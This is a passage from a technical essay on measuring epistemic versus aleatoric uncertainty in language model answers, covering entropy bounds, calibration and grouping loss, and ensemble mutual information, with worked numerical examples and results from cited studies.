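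Dividing the entropy by its maximum, log K, corrects for some of this. An entropy of 0.95 is 86 per cent of the maximum for three answers but only 28 per cent for thirty. If the entropy stays at half of its maximum while K grows, α tends to one half and the minimum epistemic uncertainty tends to 0.69 instead of zero. This correction is sensible for a multiple-choice test, where the options are listed. When a model answers in free text, there is no list of possible answers, and K depends on how improbable an answer has to be before we leave it out.

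The guarantee disappears if the list of possible answers is infinite. Sakai (2018), in *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory*, notes that Fano's limit on the entropy grows without bound as the number of answers increases. He also cites a counterexample with infinitely many answers, in which the chance of error approaches zero while the entropy stays infinite. Siu-Wai Ho and Sergio Verdú recovered a useful inequality, which Sakai extends, by fixing the overall distribution of the answers in advance. This assumption is reasonable for a source of coded messages but hard to justify for the answers to an open question.

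Sampling makes the problem less severe in practice. Thirty samples can form at most 30 groups, so the estimated entropy cannot exceed 3.40 however many answers the model could have given. Thirty samples from the million-answer prediction in the table would typically include one or two stray answers, giving an estimated entropy of 0.15 or 0.29, well below the true 0.95. This underestimate helps here because it removes most of the entropy from the many unlikely answers. Short factual answers also tend to fall into few groups. When Tomov and colleagues plotted entropy against epistemic uncertainty for one Gemma 3 model on unambiguous questions, they found that the lower bound was tight.

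### Low entropy

Low entropy gives no such guarantee for a single question. A prediction that gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.325, but its epistemic uncertainty is 0.11 if the first answer is right and 2.30 if the second is. The second theorem therefore concerns a set of questions and uses the model's average loss over them, L, which is the average of −log p(right answer). When every question has one right answer, L equals the average epistemic uncertainty.

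Choose an entropy threshold δ no higher than log 2, or 0.69, and call a prediction confident if its entropy is at or below the threshold. Let c be the share of predictions that are confident, and let γ be the number between one half and 1 for which h(γ) = δ. The theorem states that

P(EU ≤ −log γ, given H(p) ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L / (c × −log(1 − γ)).

The first step of the proof is to show that every confident prediction puts at least γ on one answer. Entropy is an average of surprises, and the smallest of them is −log p_max. If p_max were below one half, every surprise would exceed log 2, and so would the entropy, which contradicts the threshold. So p_max is at least one half. The two-stage calculation of entropy then gives H(p) ≥ h(p_max), because the second stage can add to the entropy but never reduce it. Since h falls as its argument rises from one half to 1, an entropy of at most h(γ) requires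 a top probability of at least γ. (Sason and Verdú give the lowest possible entropy for every top probability, including those below one half, and credit it to Kovalevsky and to Tebbe and Dwyer for a finite number of answers.)

If a prediction gives its top answer a probability of at least γ, its epistemic uncertainty now falls in one of two ranges. If the top answer is right, the epistemic uncertainty is at most −log γ. If it is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 1 − γ, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least −log(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the value is either at most 0.11 or at least 2.30.

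Finally, a model with a low average loss cannot make many confident errors. Each confident error adds at least −log(1 − γ) to the total loss, and no other question can offset it because a loss is never negative. The share of all questions that end in a confident error is therefore at most L/(−log(1 − γ)). Dividing by c bounds the share of confident predictions that are wrong, and subtracting that bound from 1 gives the theorem.

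Suppose γ is 0.9, the average loss is 0.5 and 60 per cent of predictions are confident. Out of 100 questions, at most 0.5/2.30 × 100, or about 22, can end in a confident error. At least 38 of the 60 confident predictions must therefore be right, which is 64 per cent. In this example, the theorem guarantees nothing once the average loss reaches 1.38. At a loss of 1.5, the same calculation allows 65 confident errors, which is more than the number of confident predictions.

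Tomov and colleagues also derive a slightly stronger version, which counts the loss from predictions that are not confident. By the first theorem, each such prediction adds at least −log α. For three answers and a threshold of 0.325, α is 0.92, so each adds at least 0.08. Counting this loss raises the guarantee in the example from 64 to 66 per cent. With 30 answers it rises only to 65 per cent, so the final statement, which omits the term, is only slightly weaker.

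A stricter threshold raises the minimum loss from each confident error but leaves fewer confident predictions. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles that loss from 2.30 to 4.61, so the guarantee improves only if more than half of the confident predictions remain confident under the new threshold.

These guarantees are weak for most uses. If 60 per cent of predictions are confident and γ is 0.9, the average loss would have to be at most 0.07 to ensure that 95 per cent of the confident predictions are right. To reach that loss, a model that gave the right answer the same probability on every question would need to give it 0.93, including on the questions where it is not confident.

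### Measuring the loss

Calculating the average loss requires a set of questions whose right answers are known. Pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts the next word in all kinds of text, so it can't replace the loss in the theorem, which is calculated over complete answers to the questions of interest.

The estimate also depends on the probability assigned to right answers that never appear among the samples. With the floor of 0.01 that Tomov and colleagues use, each missing answer adds about 4.6 to the total loss. If one right answer in ten is missing, the missing answers alone bring the average loss to 0.46. With a floor of 0.001 they would bring it to 0.69, and the guarantee in the example above would fall from about 67 per cent to 50 per cent even if every other question had no loss.

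Anyone who has the labelled questions can also count directly how many confident answers are wrong. The count will usually be more informative, because the theorem allows for the worst arrangement of losses that fits the average. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. It tested five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on about 22,000 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. Each pair consisted of a base model, which had only been pre-trained, and a version that its developers had trained further to follow instructions. An answer counted as confident if the geometric mean of its word-piece probabilities was at least 0.95.

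The base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B got 44.7 per cent of the questions wrong. If it always gave the answer it considered most likely, the right answer had a probability of at most one half whenever it was wrong, so its average loss was at least 0.447 × 0.69, or 0.31. Only 6.5 per cent of its answers were confident, so with γ at 0.95 the theorem guarantees nothing once the average loss exceeds 0.19, as it does here. Yet only 38 of the model's 1,444 confident answers were wrong. (The comparison is rough, because the geometric mean is not the probability of a group of answers with the same meaning.) The theorem is more useful for explaining why low entropy and low epistemic uncertainty go together in good models than for certifying a particular model.

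### Confident errors

The theorem permits confident errors, and further training can make them much more common. The table gives the share of confident answers that were wrong, calculated from Huang and colleagues' reported counts.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3.2% | 10.5% |
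| Qwen3-14B | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Huang and colleagues emphasize the number of confident errors, which rose 35-fold for Qwen3-8B, from 50 to 1,768. That figure somewhat overstates the change in reliability, because confident answers in general became more common after the training. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose about tenfold, from about one in 39 for the base model to about one in four for the tuned model, which is still a serious deterioration.

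More sampling would not have exposed most of these errors. Huang and colleagues took the questions that a tuned model had got confidently wrong and drew ten more answers to each. The model repeated the same false answer in 68.4 per cent of cases. They also found that semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 78 per cent of the time in base models and 51 per cent of the time in tuned ones, where chance is 50 per cent.

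Some confident errors happen even though the model can give the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again with different instructions and a different worked example in the prompt. Between 3 and 14 per cent of the answers were now wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, had named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. Simhi and colleagues found high certainty in 9 to 43 per cent of errors of this type. Epistemic uncertainty, defined as −log p(right answer), is high for these confident errors because p is the probability for one question in one prompt. It measures the error in the prediction for that prompt, and a differently worded prompt may produce a much better prediction.

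Refusals also have low entropy. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to decline questions it cannot answer will consistently say "I don't know", with entropy as low as that of a confident correct answer. If a refusal has a probability of 0.95, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.05, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 3.0. That is a fair measure of the model's ignorance, but the proof classes the refusal as a confident error, even though most users would find a refusal far less harmful than a false answer. A practical system should identify refusals separately before using entropy.

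### A change in the questions

The first theorem applies to each question separately, so its guarantee is the same for any mixture of questions that have one right answer and the same K. The second theorem's guarantee applies to users only to the extent that the labelled questions match the ones they ask. If a model has an average loss of 0.5 on a quiz and 1.5 on its users' questions, the 64 per cent guarantee from the example holds for the quiz, but there is no guarantee for the users' questions, even if the model is equally confident on both.

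Such differences are easy to find. In the PopQA results, confident errors were most frequent for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month, so a test made up of famous people and places would underestimate how often they occur. TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, is harder still because models learn the misconceptions from human writing and repeat them consistently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that average semantic entropy on this set is, as expected, lower for right answers (0.060) than for wrong ones (0.115). But semantic entropy separates the two with a score of only 0.58, where 0.5 is again chance.

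A threshold can also fail by being too strict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of confidence thresholds that determine which questions a system answers, with the aim of keeping its error rate below a limit. With thresholds set on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the system would not have answered any TriviaQA questions. Moving from one multiple-choice test (MMLU) to another (ARC) worked a little better. One model still answered 28.8 per cent of the questions, compared with 69.5 per cent when the threshold was set on ARC itself, but two others answered none. Refusing every question is safer than accepting false answers, but it makes the system useless. The remedy for both failures is to label some questions of the new kind and set the threshold again.

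### Where the proofs fail under ambiguity

Both theorems start from the assumption that p\* is at a corner. Much of the proof of the first one doesn't need it. The limit on the top probability concerns only p, so an entropy of at least δ still means that no answer has a probability above α. Every answer therefore has a surprise of at least −log α, and so does any average of these surprises. This gives

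CE(p\*, p) ≥ −log α

for every possible p\*. The cross-entropy is the total uncertainty, so high entropy still guarantees a minimum amount of total uncertainty when a question is ambiguous.

The argument fails at the step from total to epistemic uncertainty. The two are equal when p\* is at a corner, because H(p\*) is zero there. Elsewhere we have to subtract H(p\*) from the total, and p doesn't determine its size. For example, if a prediction of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 is exactly right, the total uncertainty of 0.95 is well above the minimum of 0.51, but none of it is epistemic.

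The division of confident predictions into two kinds is the first step in the second theorem's proof to fail. One AmbigQA question has two valid answers, "anagram" and "dyslexia". If each should have a probability of one half, a model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 is confident, and its top answer is right. According to the proof, its epistemic uncertainty should then be at most 0.11, but it is 0.51. The model has put too little probability on the second right answer, an error that cannot occur when a question has only one.

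The average loss now equals the average total uncertainty, so ambiguity raises it even if the model makes no errors.

A weaker form of the second theorem still holds. Epistemic uncertainty is never greater than total uncertainty, so its average is still at most L, provided that the answers used to measure the loss occur in their true proportions. With a loss of 0.5 and 60 per cent of predictions confident, at most 36 per cent of the confident predictions can have an epistemic uncertainty of 2.30 or more, as before. But the other 64 per cent are no longer guaranteed to be at or below 0.11. They could be anywhere below 2.30. The "anagram" prediction, for example, is at 0.51. The same argument allows every confident prediction to exceed 0.11.

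## What a known limit on ambiguity restores

If we knew the true distribution for an ambiguous question, we could subtract its aleatoric uncertainty from the total, and the amount of ambiguity wouldn't matter. Tomov and colleagues illustrate this with the most ambiguous case possible, a question whose K answers are all equally right. Each answer then has a true probability of 1/K, and

EU = KL(p\*‖p) = −log K − (1/K) Σ log p.

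Everything on the right-hand side comes from the prediction, so we can calculate the epistemic uncertainty exactly even though the aleatoric uncertainty is at its maximum.

| Prediction p | Entropy H(p) | EU if only the top answer is right | EU if all three answers are equally right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.98 |

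In the last two columns, one value rises as the other falls. When all the answers are equally correct, a confident, low-entropy prediction indicates high epistemic uncertainty, because the model gives its top answer more probability than other answers that should be just as likely.

Even if lower entropy is read as higher epistemic uncertainty, entropy is only a rough guide. The predictions 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 and 0.726, 0.137, 0.137 both have an entropy of 0.78, but their epistemic uncertainties are 0.68 and 0.33. Anyone who knows that p\* is uniform should use the formula instead. Tomov and colleagues concede that this case is unrealistic, since somebody who knows p\* has little left to estimate. They use it to show that ambiguity is an obstacle only when it is unknown.

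### A cap on aleatoric uncertainty

Suppose we know only that a question's aleatoric uncertainty is at most a, and that the prediction p has entropy higher than a. Then p can't equal the true distribution, so the epistemic uncertainty is above zero. To find its smallest possible value, we need the distribution closest to p among those with entropy at most a.

That distribution is a sharpened copy of the prediction. Raise every probability to a power β greater than 1, then divide by the sum so that they add up to 1 again:

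p_β = p^β / Z, where Z = Σ p^β.

A larger β moves probability towards the top answer and lowers the entropy. Lowering a language model's temperature does the same to its next-word probabilities. We choose β so that p_β has entropy exactly a. Reeb and Wolf (2013), in *Tight bound on relative entropy by entropy difference*, use this minimum as a step in a proof and credit it to thermodynamics, where β is an inverse temperature.

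A short calculation proves that no permitted truth is closer. The divergence from any p\* to the sharpened copy cannot be negative:

KL(p\*‖p_β) = β CE(p\*, p) + log Z − H(p\*) ≥ 0.

Solving for the cross-entropy and subtracting H(p\*) gives

EU ≥ −(1 − 1/β) H(p\*) − (1/β) log Z.

Since β is greater than 1, the right-hand side falls as H(p\*) rises, so under the cap it is lowest when H(p\*) = a. Therefore

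EU ≥ −(1 − 1/β) a − (1/β) log Z,

and p\* = p_β attains this value. For the prediction of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, whose entropy is 0.90, the results are as follows.

| Cap on AU | Closest possible truth | Minimum EU |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.25 | 0.933, 0.066, 0.001 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.83, 0.16, 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 or more | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 |

The first row is the familiar case of one right answer. The guaranteed minimum shrinks quickly as the cap rises. A cap of 0.50 is only a little over half of the prediction's entropy, but it reduces the guaranteed minimum by almost three quarters. Subtracting the cap from the entropy would give a minimum of 0.40, which is far too high.

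The cap doesn't lower the maximum, because the worst case, in which only the answer with the lowest predicted probability is right, has no aleatoric uncertainty and so satisfies every cap. With a cap of 0.50, the possible values run from 0.14 to 2.30.

A lower bound on the aleatoric uncertainty reduces the maximum epistemic uncertainty. If the aleatoric uncertainty is at least 0.50, the maximum falls to 1.62. The true distribution that reaches this maximum comes from raising the predicted probabilities to a negative power, which reverses their order. Even if we knew that the aleatoric uncertainty was exactly 0.50, we would know only that the epistemic uncertainty was between 0.14 and 1.62.

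A floor higher than the prediction's entropy also raises the minimum epistemic uncertainty. The true distribution closest to the prediction is then a flattened copy of it, with β between 0 and 1, and the same proof applies. If the prediction is 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and the floor is 1.0, the epistemic uncertainty is at least 1.08. This supports a remark by Tomov and colleagues that low entropy still implies high epistemic uncertainty when p\* is only close to uniform.

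Ties need separate treatment because equal probabilities stay equal when we raise them to a power β, so a uniform prediction stays uniform for every β. Its cross-entropy is log K for every possible truth, so its epistemic uncertainty is log K − H(p\*), which is at least log K − a. With three answers and a cap of 0.50, the minimum is 0.60. Subtracting the cap from the entropy usually gives the wrong minimum, but it is correct here.

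If exactly two answers tie for most probable, as in 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, sharpening cannot bring the entropy below log 2, or 0.69. For a cap a below log 2, the closest possible true distributions split all their probability between the two tied answers so that their entropy is a. The minimum is −log p_max − a, which is 0.30 for a cap of 0.50.

A long list of possible answers weakens the guarantee, as it did for unambiguous questions. With a cap of 0.50, the guaranteed minimum is 0.16 for the prediction of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but only 0.03 for the earlier 30-answer prediction, which has the same entropy.

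### What the entropy gap alone can guarantee

Information theorists have studied the closely related problem of how far apart two distributions must be, given their entropies. Their results are usually weaker than the calculation above because they use less information about the prediction.

One approach uses the total variation distance, T, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Sason (2012), in *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling*, gives a short proof of a known inequality:

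|H(p\*) − H(p)| ≤ T log(K − 1) + h(T),

where h is again the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. The proof draws one answer from each distribution in such a way that the two agree as often as possible. They then differ with probability T, and Fano's inequality limits how uncertain one can be when the other is known.

For our prediction and a cap of 0.50, the entropies differ by at least 0.40, so T must be at least 0.10. Pinsker's inequality, which *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence* (2015) states in its general form, then gives KL(p\*‖p) ≥ 2T² ≥ 0.02. The true minimum is 0.14.

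Much of the loss comes from the first step. *Maximum and minimum entropy states yielding local continuity bounds* (Hanson and Datta, 2017) lists the cases in which the quantum version of the inequality, the Audenaert–Fannes bound, is exact. In all of them, one of the two distributions puts all its probability on a single outcome, which neither our prediction nor its sharpened copy does.

Sason's refinement also uses the largest difference on any single answer, and it can help when many small differences make up the distance. It never helps with three answers, because the differences add up to zero. One answer must therefore account for all of the increase or all of the decrease, so the largest single difference equals T.

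We can get a better bound by starting from the actual prediction. *The interplay between entropy and variational distance* (Ho and Yeung, 2010) shows how to find the distribution with the lowest entropy within a given distance of another. The method moves probability from the least likely answers to the most likely one. Moving 0.20 this way turns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.8, 0.2 and 0, whose entropy is 0.50. So T must be at least 0.20, and Pinsker's inequality gives a minimum of 0.08.

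Reeb and Wolf bound the divergence without first bounding the distance. Their bound, which is 0.09 here, is the best possible given only the difference in entropy and the number of answers.

| What we know about the prediction | Method | Minimum EU with a cap of 0.50 |
|---|---|---:|
| Its entropy and K | Sason's first inequality, then Pinsker | 0.02 |
| All its probabilities | Ho and Yeung, then Pinsker | 0.08 |
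| Its entropy and K | Reeb and Wolf | 0.09 |
| All its probabilities | Sharpened copy | 0.14 |

The sharpened copy is easy to compute, so there is little reason to use the other methods when all the probabilities are available. Reeb and Wolf's bound is useful when only the entropy was recorded. They also prove that no single bound of this kind can work for every number of answers K, because if the difference in entropy stays fixed while K grows, the smallest possible divergence tends to zero. For open-ended questions, a cap on ambiguity therefore guarantees little unless we also use the whole prediction.

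### The average over questions with the same prediction

All these bounds hold even for the worst-case true distribution. We can say much more about averages if the model is calibrated, meaning that over all questions with the same prediction p, the true distributions average to p.

The proof takes three lines. For each question,

EU = CE(p\*, p) − H(p\*) = −Σ p\* log p − H(p\*).

Now average over the questions with prediction p. The term log p is the same for all of them, so only p\* changes in the first sum, and calibration lets us replace its average with p:

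mean EU = −Σ p log p − mean H(p\*) = H(p) − mean AU.

For a calibrated model, the entropy equals the average total uncertainty. If every question has one right answer, the average aleatoric uncertainty is zero, so the entropy equals the average epistemic uncertainty. Otherwise, the entropy is only an upper limit on the average epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three answers for each of ten questions, and each question has one right answer. If the model is calibrated, the first answer is right six times, the second three times and the third once. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.51 when the first answer is right, 1.20 when the second is right and 2.30 when the third is right. Its average over the ten questions is 0.90, the entropy of the prediction. If instead all ten questions are ambiguous and p\* equals p each time, the model is still calibrated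 but its epistemic uncertainty is zero, so calibration alone doesn't solve the identification problem.

If a model is calibrated, low entropy means that epistemic uncertainty is low on average across the questions with that prediction. Epistemic uncertainty is never negative, so high values must then be rare. For example, the prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.11, so at most 5 per cent of the questions with this prediction can have an epistemic uncertainty of 2.30 or more, however ambiguous they are. No similar conclusion follows from high entropy, because it could be entirely aleatoric.

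This is consistent with the reversal for uniform truths, where low entropy was a bad sign, because a confident model in that case is not calibrated. If every question had a uniform truth, the true distributions could not average to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, so a calibrated model would not make that prediction. More generally, if a model is calibrated, the mean aleatoric uncertainty of the questions that share a prediction can't exceed the prediction's entropy. Confident predictions on questions that we know to be highly ambiguous are therefore evidence of miscalibration.

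Subtracting a cap on aleatoric uncertainty from the entropy gives a lower bound on the average epistemic uncertainty, though not on that of a single question. Our prediction has an entropy of 0.90, so if the aleatoric uncertainty is at most 0.50, the average epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, although any one question could have as little as 0.14.

The identity also shows when entropy can rank predictions by epistemic uncertainty. If two predictions have entropies of 0.4 and 0.9, the second has higher average epistemic uncertainty unless its average aleatoric uncertainty is at least 0.5 higher. A good model's entropy is higher on questions with many right answers, so aleatoric uncertainty tends to rise with entropy. The better the model matches the true distributions, the less of the difference in entropy comes from epistemic uncertainty.

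### Grouping loss

Researchers on calibration know this average under another name. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use a decomposition that Meelis Kull and Peter Flach published in 2015. It divides a classifier's expected loss into three parts:

- calibration loss, the gap between the prediction and the average truth for questions with that prediction
- grouping loss, the variation of the true distributions around their average
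- irreducible loss, the randomness of the answers themselves

With the logarithmic loss, the calibration loss is a KL divergence, the grouping loss is an average KL divergence, and the aleatoric uncertainty is an average entropy. The calibration loss and grouping loss add up to the epistemic uncertainty. A calibrated model has no calibration loss, so all of its epistemic uncertainty is grouping loss.

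Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns some patients a 0.6 probability of cancer. In one subgroup every patient has cancer, and in the other 20 per cent do. If the subgroups are equal in size, the overall rate is 60 per cent, as predicted, but 0.6 is the wrong probability for every patient. The prediction's entropy is 0.67. If we take each subgroup's rate as the true probability for its members, the average aleatoric uncertainty is 0.25 and the average epistemic uncertainty is 0.42.

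*Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) traces this observation to Murphy and Winkler, who made it in 1977, before it had a name. They noted that a forecast can be right on average within each group and still differ from the true probabilities. Good accuracy doesn't rule this out either. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a classifier that is calibrated and always picks the more likely class, but whose probabilities are wrong for every input.

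Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that for the logarithmic loss, the grouping loss equals the information about the answer that the input contains and the prediction leaves out. In question answering, the input is the text of the question. When a model makes the same prediction for two questions that a better-informed reader could tell apart by their wording, it has failed to use some of that information. The grouping loss fits the usual idea of epistemic uncertainty well, and a formula that uses only p cannot recover it because it depends on information that p leaves out.

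### When the model is not calibrated

Real models are rarely calibrated exactly. Let c be the average of the true distributions over the questions with prediction p. The same derivation then gives

mean EU = CE(c, p) − mean AU = H(c) + KL(c‖p) − mean AU.

The entropy H(p) no longer appears in the formula, and it is no longer even an upper limit on the average epistemic uncertainty. Suppose each question has one right answer, and a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but the first is right only 70 per cent of the time. The entropy is 0.33, while the average epistemic uncertainty is 0.76. If the model is underconfident, the entropy overstates the average epistemic uncertainty. For example, if the first answer is right 98 per cent of the time, the average is only 0.15.

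We can estimate how large the effect might be from the confident errors that Huang and colleagues counted. Suppose the top answer has a probability of 0.95, each question has one right answer, and we count only whether the top answer is right. The entropy is then 0.20. At the base version of Qwen3-8B's error rate of 2.6 per cent, the average epistemic uncertainty would be roughly 0.13. At the instruction-tuned version's 25.6 per cent, it would be roughly 0.81. The same entropy would therefore overstate the base version's epistemic uncertainty, and would understate the instruction-tuned version's by a factor of about four.

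Developers can correct some miscalibration by recalibrating, or replacing each prediction p with an estimate of c from labelled questions. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that this can remove the calibration loss but not the grouping loss, because the new prediction is a function of the old one and so contains no more information about the question. A worked example in *Classifier Calibration* (2021) has a total logarithmic loss of 1.12, of which 0.64 is irreducible and 0.48 is epistemic. Perfect recalibration would remove 0.29 of the epistemic part and leave 0.19. Entropy would then equal the average total uncertainty again, but we would still need to know the aleatoric part to find the remaining epistemic part.

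The identity also requires a strong form of calibration, in which the whole list of probabilities is right on average. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that estimating this takes many samples, so researchers often check only whether the top answer is right as often as its probability implies. The identity can still fail for a model that passes this check. Suppose the model predicts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the true distributions average to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The top answer is perfectly calibrated, yet the average total uncertainty is 1.12 instead of 0.90. For a model that has passed only the weaker check, the identity applies only to the question of whether the top answer is right.

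Finding questions that share a prediction is also difficult, because two open questions almost never lead to exactly the same list of probabilities. Researchers therefore put similar predictions into bins. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that binning inflates the grouping loss, because each bin mixes questions for which the model made different predictions. Their estimator subtracts this inflation.

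### Where knowledge of ambiguity could come from

The most reliable source of a limit on ambiguity is the design of the task. An arithmetic problem has one right answer, and a request to predict the roll of a fair die has six equally likely ones. Tomov and colleagues argue that most uses of language models have no known limit, since a language task can have almost any pattern of ambiguity. A single limit for a whole dataset would often be too loose to help. In MAQA\*, their set of questions with several right answers, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty averages 1.11 with a standard deviation of 0.44. A limit that covered nearly all the questions would have to be around 2, and it would not guarantee any epistemic uncertainty in a prediction with an entropy below that.

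The number of right answers may be easier to find out than the aleatoric uncertainty, and it gives a simpler bound. If at most m answers are right, the closest possible truth keeps the model's m most likely answers and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Therefore

EU ≥ −log(sum of the m highest probabilities).

For the prediction of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the minimum epistemic uncertainty is 0.51 with one right answer, 0.11 with two and zero with three. Having two right answers also caps the aleatoric uncertainty at log 2, but that cap alone would guarantee only 0.05 of epistemic uncertainty, because the third answer could still have a small true probability. A person can often say that a question has at most two right answers without knowing how probable each one is.

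Labelled data can put an upper limit on the average aleatoric uncertainty. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the inputs that share a prediction into smaller groups with similar features, then compare the groups' average outcomes. In their illustration, a classifier assigns a probability of 0.7 to two groups whose actual rates are 0.6 and 0.8. If the groups are equal in size, their average entropy is 0.59, compared with 0.61 for the prediction. The mean aleatoric uncertainty can't exceed 0.59, so the mean epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.02. Finer groups can raise this lower bound, as long as each contains enough examples for a reliable average. With this method, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in pre-trained vision and language models, especially when the test data differed from the training data.

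But data with one label per question can only lower the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. If each question appears once with one answer, the data are always consistent with every question having a single right answer that the model failed to predict. Showing that some of the uncertainty is aleatoric requires more, such as several independent answers to the same question. Perez-Lebel and colleagues mention this as a special setting where estimating the true probabilities is feasible. For factual questions, answers from several people may mix real ambiguity with their own ignorance, so even repeated labels need careful interpretation.

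We could also estimate the aleatoric uncertainty by averaging the entropies of a group of models, which might take less work. However, Schweighofer and colleagues warn that this average is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true value, and that it depends heavily on which models are in the group.

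## Whether disagreement among several models solves the problem

If we put the same question to several models, we can measure how far apart their predictive distributions are, as well as how spread out the average of those distributions is. The non-identifiability proof concerns scores that use a single distribution, so it doesn't immediately rule out a score that compares several. Bayesian researchers have long used disagreement between models to measure epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues argue that this measure also fails when questions have several right answers. They are right about individual questions, but the case against disagreement averaged over many questions is less simple.

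### Mutual information

In Bayesian inference, a posterior distribution describes how plausible each setting θ of a model's parameters is, given the training data. Each setting produces its own prediction p_θ, and the overall prediction p̄ is the average of these, weighted by plausibility. An ensemble approximates the posterior with a few separately trained models, usually weighted equally, which takes less computation.

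Under this definition, epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information (MI) between the answer and the parameters:

MI = H(p̄) − mean H(p_θ).

The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty. The mean entropy of the members' predictions is the aleatoric part, because it is the uncertainty we would expect to remain if we knew the right parameters. The difference between the two is the epistemic part, which is how much we would expect to learn about the answer from finding out the right parameters.

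Three ensembles of two models can have the same average prediction and very different mutual information.

| Members' predictions | Average prediction | Entropy of the average | Mean entropy of the members | MI |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

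The entropy of the average prediction is 0.69 for all three ensembles, so it can't measure epistemic uncertainty under the Bayesian definition either. Mutual information differs across the three ensembles. It also differs between Ellsberg's urns. It is 0.20 for Urn I, if we treat each of the 101 possible mixtures as an ensemble member, and zero for Urn II, whose mixture we know. Peirce wanted a second number beside the probability, and mutual information is a reasonable candidate.

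### Disagreement and the truth

When a question has one right answer, high mutual information guarantees some error in the average prediction. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction, because the members' entropies are never negative. So when mutual information is high, that entropy is high too, and the bound for unambiguous questions applies. For example, with two possible answers and a mutual information of at least 0.5, the average prediction gives neither answer a probability above 0.80, so its epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.22.

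The argument for low mutual information is less rigorous. Tomov and colleagues reason that accurate members put nearly all their probability on the right answer, so their entropies are close to zero and the mutual information is close to the entropy of the average. This holds for accurate members but can fail for others. For example, two models that both give 0.5 to each of two answers have zero mutual information, but if only one answer is right, their epistemic uncertainty is 0.69.

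When a question is ambiguous, high mutual information also no longer guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues prove this by letting the true distribution equal the ensemble's average. The epistemic uncertainty KL(p\*‖p̄) is then zero, however much the members disagree. If three models answer the question about type 2 diabetes and each is certain of a different drug, their mutual information is 1.10, the maximum for three answers. If the three drugs are equally right, the average matches the true distribution and the epistemic uncertainty is zero. With the true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 used earlier, it would be only 0.07.

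Models can also agree on a mistake. If all three models assign probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 to three answers, and only the third answer is right, the mutual information is zero but the epistemic uncertainty is 4.61. *Position* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) describes the same failure in image classifiers, which can all be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar kind of input. Language models seem especially prone to it because they learn from much of the same text and pick up the same misconceptions.

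No other formula for disagreement would avoid these cases. The two truths in the non-identifiability proof can be compared with p̄ instead of p, and every score computed from the members' predictions is the same under both truths. The proof therefore extends to ensembles unless we assume something about how the members relate to the truth.

### Mutual information as an average

Bayesians do assume something: that the truth is one of the members, with the probability that the posterior gives it. Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, start from the same definition as Tomov and colleagues, KL(p\*‖p̄), and deal with the unknown p\* by drawing it from the posterior. The average divergence is then

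mean KL(p_θ‖p̄) = mean Σ p_θ log p_θ − Σ (mean p_θ) log p̄ = −mean H(p_θ) + H(p̄) = MI.

The middle step holds because log p̄ is the same for every member and the mean of p_θ is p̄. So if the posterior is correct, mutual information equals the expected epistemic uncertainty as Tomov and colleagues define it.

In the example with three drugs, each member of the ensemble is certain of a different drug, so the ensemble allows for three possible truths, in each of which only one drug is right. Whichever drug that is, the epistemic uncertainty is 1.10, as the mutual information implies. In the counterexample all three drugs are equally right, a possibility to which the ensemble assigns zero probability.

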